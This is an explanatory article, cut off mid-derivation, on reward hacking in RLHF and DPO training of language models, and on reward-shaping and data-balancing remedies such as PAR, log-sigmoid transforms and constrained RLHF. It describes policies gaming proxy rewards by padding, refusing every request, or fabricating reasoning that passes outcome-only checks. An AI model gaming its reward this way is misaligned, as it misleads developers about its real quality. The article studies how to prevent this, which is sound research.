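# Preventing reward exploitation in preference-based fine-tuning by controlling reward distributions and balancing training data

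## How preference-based fine-tuning works and how a policy exploits its reward

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model using comparisons between responses. A person or another language model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Many such comparisons together stand in for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

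The policy is the language model being trained. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The reference model is this training's starting point, and a penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from it.

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a policy to raise a score that only estimates the quality of its responses. The policy can therefore raise its score by exploiting flaws in the estimate, without getting better at the intended task. This is called reward exploitation, or reward hacking. It often takes the form of degenerate behaviour, a response pattern that the policy uses whatever the prompt because the pattern scores well, such as padding every answer or refusing every request. The target behaviour is what the developers wanted, for example refusing harmful requests and answering the rest. One family of remedies controls how reward is distributed over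 the responses that training reinforces, and another balances the kinds of example used to train the reward model or the policy.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. Developers fit that number to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a judge preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

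P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that judges will pick A 73% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B. When the judge picked B, training moves the two scores towards each other.

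Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. Lambert points out that adding any constant to all the scores leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score means little on its own. The formula also sets no upper limit on the gap between scores. Widening the gap from 1 to 3 raises the predicted preference to 95% and lowers the loss on a correctly ordered pair to 0.05, and a gap of 10 would lower the loss further.

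The comparisons are fairly crude. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's early RLHF work, in which labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt and the developers split each ranking into pairs (nine responses make 36). Every pair counted the same, whether the two responses were almost equally good or one was excellent and the other terrible.

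### Maximizing the score under a penalty

With a reward model in hand, training looks for the policy that maximizes the average score minus a penalty for drift. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y on some prompt, and ref(y) for the reference model's probability. The objective is:

maximize: average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / ref(y)) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on responses the reference model rarely produces. β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

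This penalty blocks some kinds of exploitation completely. If the policy gives any probability to a response that is impossible under the reference model, the divergence is infinite, which, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues note, keeps the policy away from outputs such as gibberish. When β is small, however, the penalty for favoring a rare response is low. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 2% has a divergence of log 50, or about 3.9, which is then multiplied by β.

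The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives it by setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a multiplier η that makes the probabilities sum to one:

r(y) − β · (1 + log(π(y) / ref(y))) + η = 0

Solving for π(y) gives:

π(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses to the prompt. Before normalization by Z, the score multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β). Scoring β higher than another response multiplies a response's odds relative to it by about 2.7, and scoring 10β higher multiplies them by about 22,000. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a wide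 spread of reward scores weakens the penalty's effect.

### PPO and GRPO

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Training therefore relies on sampled responses and normally stops well short of the formula's optimum, but the formula still shows the direction in which training pushes the policy.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a critic network predicts the score to expect from each point in a response. The advantage is the difference between the outcome and this prediction. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The objective is clipped so that moving probabilities far from their old values in a single update brings no further gain. The KL penalty is subtracted from the reward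 at every token. PPO requires four models in memory at once: the policy, reference model, reward model and critic.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and computes each one's advantage from the group itself:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and so do scores of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the gaps. When all the responses in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient for that prompt.

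GRPO's most prominent successes used rewards computed by a rule, such as one that checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, trained its first version, R1-Zero, only on rules for accuracy and format. According to Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, the developers avoided neural reward models at that stage to prevent reward hacking, and added learned preference rewards only in the last of the full R1's four training stages. Rule-based rewards let researchers study a training method without interference from a reward model's errors, so a good result with them does not show how well the method handles those errors. Rules also have gaps, because if a rule checks only the final answer, a correct answer with fabricated reasoning gets the same reward as one with honest reasoning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*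 (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem process-outcome decoupling.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with both the separate reward model and the sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The idea is to run the formula for the optimum backwards. If every score function has a best policy, then every policy is the best one for some score function. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives:

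r(y) = β · log(π(y) / ref(y)) + β · log Z

The first term is the implicit reward of the response. It is positive when the policy makes the response likelier than the reference model does, and negative when it makes it less likely. The second term is the one that nobody can compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes through the same substitution. It leaves a loss that needs only the policy, the reference model and pairs of chosen and rejected responses:

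loss = −log σ( β · log(π(chosen) / ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / ref(rejected)) )

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, on every pair. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards become +0.07 and −0.07, and the loss falls only to 0.63. Reaching the 73% preference of the earlier example would require the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's to grow to about 22,000 times its starting value. Whole responses have tiny probabilities, so such a change is less extreme than it sounds, but the loss still favors widening the gap for a long time.

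The gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly and little weight to pairs that it separates well. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, so it can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely.

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, often with responses from another model. It has no explicit reward model to exploit, but the pairs reflect the same judges' habits, and responses outside the pairs get no direct supervision. The DPO paper left open how reward over-optimization would appear in DPO and whether a slight decrease in performance in one of its plots was an example.

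### Proxy reward, gold reward and win rates

The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, which is the reward model's output in PPO and the implicit reward in DPO. It is a substitute for true quality, which nobody observes directly. Wang, Tian and colleagues define the proxy gap as true quality minus proxy reward for each prompt and response. They say reward hacking occurs when optimization shifts probability towards responses with a high proxy reward while true quality falls. Here, the term also covers a policy whose proxy reward rises while its true quality stays the same.

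Reward exploitation gets worse as training continues. Early on, a higher proxy reward tends to go with better responses, because the policy still writes the kind of text found in the reward model's training comparisons. Strong optimization then leads the policy to write text that those comparisons hardly covered. The reward model scores this text on surface features that happened to go with approval in its training data, such as length, formatting or an authoritative tone. These features are also easier to produce than good reasoning.

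To detect reward exploitation, developers need a measure of quality that is not used in training. This measure, called a gold reward, is more trusted than the training reward and may come from fresh human judgements, a stronger reward model or known correct answers. Anthropic used a modest version in its 2022 study of RLHF, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues summarize. Its researchers split their comparisons in half, fitted one preference model to each half, trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward. Both halves came from the same pool of judges, so the test could miss biases those judges shared. If they preferred long answers, for example, both models would have learned to score them highly.

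Published results more often report a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to that of a fixed comparison model. A win rate of 50% means parity. The judge is often a language model, and both human and model judges tend to favour longer responses, so a policy can win more often by padding. A length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the two responses were equally long. The usual method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts with the length difference as one of the inputs, then computes the predicted win rate with that difference set to zero. This corrects only for length, so the result still includes any advantage a policy gains by sounding confident.

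### A rare response that the reward overrates

Gans gives a small example in which optimizing a reward that looks reasonable leads to a bad result. The reference model has only three possible responses to one prompt. Each has a true acceptability, which is the probability that it is acceptable to the user, and some amount of a spurious feature that the reward model has learned to reward. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious feature.

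| Response | Reference probability | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

C is the worst response and has the highest score. Against A, it loses 0.30 on acceptability and gains 0.32 on the spurious feature.

The proxy reward's errors are hard to notice on ordinary samples. Over responses drawn from the reference model, the correlation between proxy reward and true acceptability is about 0.88. In random pairs of different responses, the proxy reward ranks the better one higher 92% of the time. All the errors involve C, and about 96% of random draws of two responses do not contain C.

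Gans works out the optimal policy only in the limit as β goes to zero, where it always answers with C. The formula for the optimum also gives the policy at positive values of β. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the reference probabilities of A, B and C by exp(6.2), exp(4.8) and exp(6.4), or about 493, 122 and 602. Dividing each product by their total gives probabilities of 77%, 19% and 4%. At β = 0.005, the reward gap of 0.02 between C and A multiplies C's probability relative to A's by exp(4), or about 55. The reference policy favors A over C by a factor of 24.5, so C becomes more likely than A.

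| Policy | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| β = 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| β = 0.005 | 31% | ≈0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Limit, β → 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, but true acceptability peaks at about 0.86, when β is near 0.035, and then falls sharply. Once β is below roughly 0.008, the policy is worse than the model it started from. Researchers look for the same rise and fall when they plot gold reward against proxy reward.

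At moderate pressure, optimization mainly eliminates B, which the reward correctly scores below A. The reversal comes once B is gone, because the only choice left to optimize is between A and C, and the reward ranks those two in the wrong order. GRPO's normalization would sharpen the reversal. In a group of two As, one B and one C, the advantages are about +0.47 for each A, −1.72 for B and +0.78 for C, so A and C both gain. In a group of three As and one C, each A gets −0.58 and C gets +1.73, even though their scores differ by only 0.02.

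This example is constructed and finely balanced. If acceptability carried 62% of the weight in the proxy reward instead of 60%, A would have the top score and the problem would disappear. A slightly better reward model would therefore be enough here, but nobody can measure a real reward model to within two percentage points on responses it has almost never seen. Real policies also choose among far more than three responses, which makes it more likely that some bad response has a high score. However, a sampling algorithm can reinforce only the responses it samples. A response with a 2% probability appears in about 15% of groups of eight, while one with a probability of one in a billion may never appear during training.

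### Where one can intervene

Developers can change the scores before the policy trains on them. In the example, a ceiling of 0.62 would give A and C equal scores, and C's share at β = 0.005 would drop from 69% to about 4%. But developers have to know where to set the ceiling, because a ceiling of 0.64 would have no effect.

If training pairs are built by sampling several responses and always taking the highest-scoring one as the chosen response, C will be chosen every time it appears. Taking a response from below the top as the chosen one may work better. One can also add terms to the DPO loss that maintain the chosen response's implicit reward as well as its lead over the rejected response.

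The remaining options concern data. The reward model overrates C because its comparisons rarely included C, so developers can collect or construct comparisons that do. They can also change the mix of prompts on which the policy trains. If nine in ten of those prompts should be refused, a policy that refuses everything gives the right kind of response nine times in ten, so it has little to gain from learning which prompts to refuse and which to answer, even with a flawless reward model.

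## Bounding the reward signal

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to text that the reward model can score accurately. Its success depends partly on how often the reference model produces responses with extreme scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives conditions under which the penalty is enough and under which it fails.

### When a KL penalty is not enough

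Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. Both vary from response to response, and the key property is how often the error takes extreme values. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of exceeding t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of stock-market returns, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

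If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Such a policy raises the probability of scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Because these responses score at least t, they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence approaches zero as t grows.

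Suppose, for instance, that the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time gains about 15 in average reward, at a divergence of about 0.15. A policy that produces responses scoring above a million once in 100,000 responses also gains about 15, but its divergence is only 0.0003. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, any policy that gains 15 has a divergence of at least 112.5.

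When the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, the extreme scores come from the error. A policy can then earn very high reward while its true quality stays at the reference model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. In the example above, a response scoring over a million has a reference probability of one in 10^18, so a sampling algorithm would almost never draw one. They think reward and divergence would more likely grow together.

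The light-tailed case is more hopeful. If quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as β goes to zero. This can fail if quality and error are not independent. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a larger spread for responses of middling quality, and zero for all others. It averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model has no overall bias. Yet nearly all the responses with the very highest scores are mediocre ones with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to its starting level.

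They then tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method from work on jailbreaks. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. That gain is very small for so much divergence, so the search showed no sign of heavy tails. However, it covered a tiny part of the space, and light-tailed rewards only suggest that the errors are light-tailed.

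This did not explain why policies over-optimize learned reward models under ordinary conditions, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had shown in 2023. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that error and quality are not independent. They are also dependent in the three-response example, where response C has the most of the spurious feature and the lowest acceptability. Bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tailed disaster by construction, but for reward models like these two, the more practical reason to do it is that very high scores stop tracking quality.

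They caution that the bound has to apply to each response's score. Bounding the average reward instead limits how much the policy can gain from it, and the best policies then keep their divergence, and therefore their improvement in quality, near zero. They also warn that a bound can introduce its own error. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

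### Clipping, standardizing and min-max scaling

Reward shaping passes the reward model's score through a function before the policy trains on it. The simplest functions use statistics of the scores seen during training. Here, r is the score, μ is the running mean and s is the running standard deviation.

Clipping cuts off scores more than one standard deviation from the mean:

f(r) = μ − s if r < μ − s; r if it lies between; μ + s if r > μ + s

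Every response above the ceiling gets the same reward, so the policy gains nothing by raising a score that is already above it. But the ceiling is set one standard deviation above the mean reward, so it rises as the policy pushes the mean up. With a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling is 4 when the mean is 3, and 7 when the mean reaches 6. A fixed ceiling, such as min(r, 5), doesn't move, but someone has to choose its value.

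Standardizing subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

f(r) = (r − μ) / s

Standardizing rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation keeps them on a convenient scale for training but sets no upper limit. An outlier ten standard deviations above the mean still gets a reward of 10.

Min-max scaling uses the lowest and highest scores seen so far:

f(r) = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

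Min-max scaling puts rewards between 0 and 1. At any given moment, standardizing and min-max scaling are both linear in the raw score, so they affect the optimal policy only by changing the effective KL coefficient β. If scores have ranged from −5 to 5, min-max scaling divides score differences by 10, which is equivalent to increasing β tenfold. If the policy then reaches 15, the range doubles to 20 and each point of raw score counts half as much as before. Min-max scaling therefore acts as a KL penalty that tightens whenever the policy reaches a new high score.

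### The log-sigmoid transform

A curved function can do more, because it changes how much one gap in score counts relative to another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived such a function from a definition of the goal. They wanted the policy to sample responses as the reference model would, given that the response is "good". By Bayes' rule, that means multiplying each reference probability by the probability that the response is good, with an exponent to set the strength:

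π(y) ∝ ref(y) · P(good | y)^(1/β)

The optimum of ordinary training multiplies ref(y) by exp(f/β), where f is the reward that training uses. The two expressions agree when f is the logarithm of P(good | y). If "good" means "better than some reference response", the Bradley-Terry model supplies the probability, and the shaped reward is:

f(r) = log σ(r − r_ref)

The log-sigmoid transform is almost linear far below the reference score r_ref and flattens towards zero above it. For instance, if two responses would beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time, a person would hardly notice a difference between them. At β = 1, the raw score still multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10, while the log-sigmoid transform multiplies them by 1.01.

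The reference score should correspond to a good response that the policy can produce. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used the 85th percentile of the reference model's scores on each prompt. They estimated it from 64 sampled responses, assuming the scores were normally distributed. For harmlessness, they based the reference score on variations of "I can't answer that".

The logarithm also gives a sensible way to add several rewards. Suppose one response beats its reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, because the second response's large lead on one quality offsets its low score on the other. Adding log-sigmoids is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 against 0.45 and favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

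They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, tried many strengths of the KL penalty, and compared policies at equal divergence. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every level of divergence, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. It also reduced two shortcuts that the raw reward had encouraged, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. Neither half of the transform worked alone. Subtracting the reference score changed nothing, as expected, since that constant cancels, and applying the log-sigmoid without that subtraction made results worse. A fixed cut-off at zero has no consistent meaning when each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary offset.

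### Rank calibration

One can also discard the size of the score and keep only its rank. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define the calibrated reward of a response as the probability that it outscores a fresh response from the reference model to the same prompt, with ties counting half:

f(y) = P(r(z) < r(y)) + ½ · P(r(z) = r(y)), where z comes from the reference model

The calibrated score always lies between 0 and 1. If ties are negligible, the calibrated scores of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly over that range, on every prompt and with any reward model. Replacing the raw score with any increasing function of it gives the same result. This consistency is useful because raw scores are not comparable across prompts. The relation between raw score and rank varied considerably across ten random prompts with 100 responses each.

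Developers estimate the calibrated reward by sampling K responses per prompt in advance and calculating the fraction that the new response beats. With the K = 100 that Balashankar and colleagues used, a standard bound puts the error below about 0.14 with 95% probability. Any response that beats all 100 samples scores exactly 1, regardless of the margin, which gives the estimate a practical ceiling.

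They trained a PaLM 2 model with PPO and had a larger model judge the results. Calibration alone gave a better balance of win rate and divergence than three competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched them on summarization. It also performed about as well as GRPO. They also report less reward hacking. The judge agreed with human labels only about 77% of the time, so the smaller differences should be read with some caution.

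The calibrated reward, u, can be transformed further. If users will see the best of N samples, Balashankar and colleagues found that an increasing exponential such as e^(10u) works well because it emphasizes the top of the range, where the winning sample will come from. Flattening the top is therefore not always the right choice, even when the reward is bounded. If an attacker will retry a prompt until the model produces something harmful, a negative exponential works better because it concentrates training on the worst responses. These functions improved the corresponding win rates by 3 to 8% over the alternatives.

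Ranks can also magnify a small error. In the three-response example, C outscored A by only 0.02, but calibration widens that lead to 0.255, with rewards of 0.99 for C, 0.735 for A and 0.245 for B. The highest average true acceptability at any β is then about 0.82, compared with 0.86 with the raw proxy reward. Rank calibration gives C a high reward because C is rare in the reference model and outscores nearly everything that model usually writes.

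### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several of these functions and proposed one of their own, Preference as Reward (PAR):

f(r) = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a response that the reference model wrote to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the PAR reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. With several reference responses, PAR averages these probabilities, which makes it a soft version of rank calibration where a narrow win counts as little more than one half. A narrow lead therefore stays narrow. In the three-response example, all the differences are small, so the sigmoid is nearly a straight line with slope ¼, and PAR does little more than multiply β by four.

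Two principles guided the choice: the reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so r − r_ref starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. As the policy improves, the curve flattens and further increases in score add less and less reward. In the experiments, centred functions gave higher win rates than uncentred ones. When Fu and colleagues shifted a steep sigmoid three points to the right, the policy learned slowly at first and exploited the reward later.

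The results also suggest where the shaped reward should level off. Across shaping methods, the reward model's predicted preference followed the win rate measured by a separate judge up to about 0.8, after which the relation weakened. A predicted preference of 0.8 corresponds to a centred score of only 1.4.

Suppose two responses have centred scores of 2 and 6. PAR turns these into 0.881 and 0.998. With β = 0.1, the raw scores multiply the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. PAR multiplies the odds by e^1.17, or about 3.2.

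That comparison favors PAR because it uses the same β for both rewards. If β is lowered to 0.0029, PAR also produces a factor of e^40. A fair comparison has to retune β for each reward, or compare policies at equal divergence, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did. They needed a smaller penalty with the transformed reward to reach the same divergence. Retuning β cannot undo the change in relative emphasis. Going from 2 to 6 adds twice as much reward as going from 0 to 2 with raw scores, but less than a third as much with PAR.

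Retuning also doesn't change the order of responses. PAR with a single reference response is strictly increasing, so if the reward model scores a bad response above a good one, PAR ranks them the same way, and with β close to zero the policy will still converge to the bad one. The same holds for the log-sigmoid transform and both kinds of linear scaling. Clipping and estimated ranks can produce ties, but they never reverse the order. Shaping can therefore only reduce what the policy gains from the reward model's mistake, and correcting the mistake requires a better reward model.

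### The comparison of shaping methods

Fu and colleagues (revised 2026) ran their main comparison with PPO on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They used UltraFeedback Binarized, a public set of preference pairs, and kept about 33,000 pairs after filtering. They first fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses for two epochs (passes through the data) to produce the reference model. A reward model trained on the same pairs ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. They then trained a policy with each method for one epoch.

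The table shows the results after that epoch. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures win rates on single instructions, here against the reference model with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. For MT-Bench, the same judge scores two-turn conversations from 0 to 10. WARM, ODIN and Reg change the reward model instead of shaping its output. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN separates length from quality, and Reg adds a regularization term to reward-model training.

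| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | MT-Bench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50.00% | 899 | 5.150 | 3.975 | 4.563 |
| Unshaped PPO | 0.10% | 2008 | 2.150 | 1.700 | 1.925 |
| WARM | 60.67% | 1073 | 5.525 | 3.938 | 4.731 |
| ODIN | 0.00% | 3672 | 1.375 | 1.338 | 1.356 |
| Reg | 0.00% | 1868 | 1.513 | 1.388 | 1.450 |
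| Standardizing | 0.03% | 3183 | 1.713 | 1.300 | 1.506 |
| Clipping | 0.00% | 3096 | 1.288 | 1.225 | 1.256 |
| Min-max | 66.98% | 1159 | 5.750 | 4.013 | 4.881 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile | 47.56% | 1556 | 5.538 | 4.100 | 4.819 |
| PAR | 70.81% | 1207 | 5.813 | 4.313 | 5.063 |

Five of the nine policies lost almost every comparison with the model they started from, which means that training had ruined them. Fu and colleagues quote the response of a policy trained with unshaped PPO to a request for slides about chip design in aerospace. The response strings together phrases about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". A policy from a later experiment, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, wrote at length about Caribbean beaches and gave no prices.

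Surprisingly, training with clipped rewards still collapsed, even though clipping bounds the reward. A plausible explanation is that the ceiling moves with the running mean, so the policy can increase its reward indefinitely by raising that mean. Fu and colleagues did not test this directly, but in a separate run, fixed ceilings reduced exploitation, and lower ceilings reduced it more.

Min-max scaling came within four points of PAR, although it is only a linear rescaling, equivalent to a larger β. Unshaped PPO might therefore have done better with a stronger KL penalty. The training details give a single KL coefficient of 0.005 and mention no retuning for each method. At that setting, even PAR would multiply the odds in the earlier example by e^23. When Fu and colleagues raised the coefficient for unshaped PPO from 0.01 to 0.1 in another experiment, the win rate improved as the proxy reward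 fell. The table is therefore good evidence that unshaped rewards are dangerous under a weak penalty, but it does little to show that shaping beats a well-chosen penalty. It may also understate how well the log-sigmoid transform can work, since the transform did well in 2024 when its inventors tuned the penalty. Here its raw win rate was 53.8%, and correcting for length brought it below 50%.

The better argument for PAR over min-max scaling is its performance in longer training. When Fu and colleagues ran the three best methods for a second epoch, win rates fell under min-max scaling and WARM but stayed high under PAR. A single reference response per prompt worked as well as ten, so PAR requires only modest extra computation. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for peak performance, the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is a longer period in which both reward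 and win rate are high, so stopping at exactly the right moment matters less. The reward curve levels off during that period, so developers can use it to decide when to stop without running an outside evaluation.

### Other models and algorithms

A second set of experiments compared PAR only with the unshaped reward, using Anthropic's helpfulness data and GPT-5-nano as the judge. It covered four base models and added GRPO, DPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), which uses a critic, as PPO does, but does not clip its updates.

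With PPO, three of the four models exploited the unshaped reward. Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps, and Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed, while PAR kept Llama's win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with or without PAR. With A2C, training on the unshaped reward failed for both Gemma models but was stable for the other two.

PAR made less difference under GRPO:

- On Gemma2-2B, training was stable with and without PAR.
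- On Gemma2-9B, both versions showed mild exploitation late in training.
- On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped reward and ended near 62% with PAR.
- On Qwen3-4B, the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead, at about 84% against 81%.

Fu and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which GRPO lacks. Large, scattered rewards are hard for a critic to predict, and its errors cause unstable updates. PAR keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25. They also prove a bound on the variance of the return, but with their discount factor of 0.999, it allows a variance of a million. The critic's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR, which supports their explanation.

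GRPO's own normalization may be a further reason, because it removes the overall scale of the gaps between scores. When most of a group scores far above the reference, normalization restores the incentive to raise scores further, which the sigmoid was supposed to remove. For example, in a group of four responses with centred scores of 4, 4, 4 and 8, PAR compresses the gap between 4 and 8 to less than 0.02, but the advantages are the same as with raw scores. PAR can still matter in more varied groups. With centred scores of 0, 2 and 6, the middle response has an advantage of −0.27 under the raw reward and +0.41 under PAR.

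DPO, which has no explicit reward to shape, was a strong competitor. It reached a win rate of about 74% on Llama 3.1 8B, well above GRPO with or without PAR, and it did best on Gemma2-9B in the GRPO comparison. It lost to PAR with PPO on Gemma2-2B, and its win rate of about 77% on Qwen3-4B was below that of both versions of GRPO. For dialogue data of this kind, DPO is a simpler option than reward shaping for a developer whose PPO run keeps collapsing.

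To check the judge, GPT-5-nano, two authors labelled 200 comparisons between a PAR-trained Gemma2-2B and its reference model. One preferred the PAR policy 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%, although each agreed with the judge on only about three in four comparisons. The check did not include unshaped policies, but a judge needs little precision to detect a win rate of zero.

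### Setting the limit by measurement

The shaping functions set in advance where the reward levels off. An alternative is to measure the point at which a higher score stops meaning better quality, and to hold the score there during training. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2023) does this for rewards that combine several reward models, each measuring a different aspect of a text. Each model has its own threshold beyond which it stops being a useful guide. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between the models strongly affects where these thresholds lie, so developers can't safely measure each model's threshold on its own and reuse it when the models are combined.

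Once the thresholds θ_i are known, the task is to keep the average score of each reward model at its threshold while staying close to the reference model. This is a constrained optimization problem, and one can handle it with a Lagrangian:

L(π, μ) = Σ μ_i · (average of r_i − θ_i) − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

The multipliers μ_i weight the reward models. Training alternates between two steps, which *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes as the usual procedure for constrained RLHF. The first step updates the policy to increase L, and the second updates each multiplier to decrease it. A multiplier grows when the average score for its reward is below the threshold, giving that reward more weight in the next policy update, and shrinks when the average is above it.

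In textbook versions, the multipliers can't go below zero, and at zero the policy ignores the reward. Moskovitz and colleagues use a tanh function to let the multipliers range from −1 to 1, so when a score overshoots its threshold, training may push the policy to lower it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which used the method as a baseline, replaced the tanh with clipping because the tanh made the multipliers respond too slowly, and they stayed high for too long after the policy had met its constraints.

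This limit applies to the average score, so some responses can score far above the threshold as long as others stay below it. PAR, by contrast, reduces the incentive to raise any single response's score too far.

Finding the threshold takes considerable resources. The 2025 replication trained PPO policies with no KL penalty, let them exploit the reward, and plotted their scores against a gold reward model's to see where quality peaked. This requires at least one training run that will be discarded and a gold reward model to score it. Moskovitz and colleagues shortened the process with a gradient-free search that looks for the thresholds within a single run. The search still needs a trusted measure of quality, and a developer with plenty of trusted measurements could also use them to pick a checkpoint.

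The same idea applies to best-of-n selection, which avoids the compute needed for fine-tuning. The model samples n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Strictly increasing shaping functions have no effect here because they don't change which response is selected, but developers can control n. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as n grows, average true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the best n is at the peak, which they call the hacking threshold.

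Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds that peak from a sample of responses that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles u between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has a percentile with density n·u^(n−1), so the average true quality is:

Q(n) = ∫ q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

where q(u) is the true quality of responses at percentile u. The peak is where the derivative with respect to n is zero:

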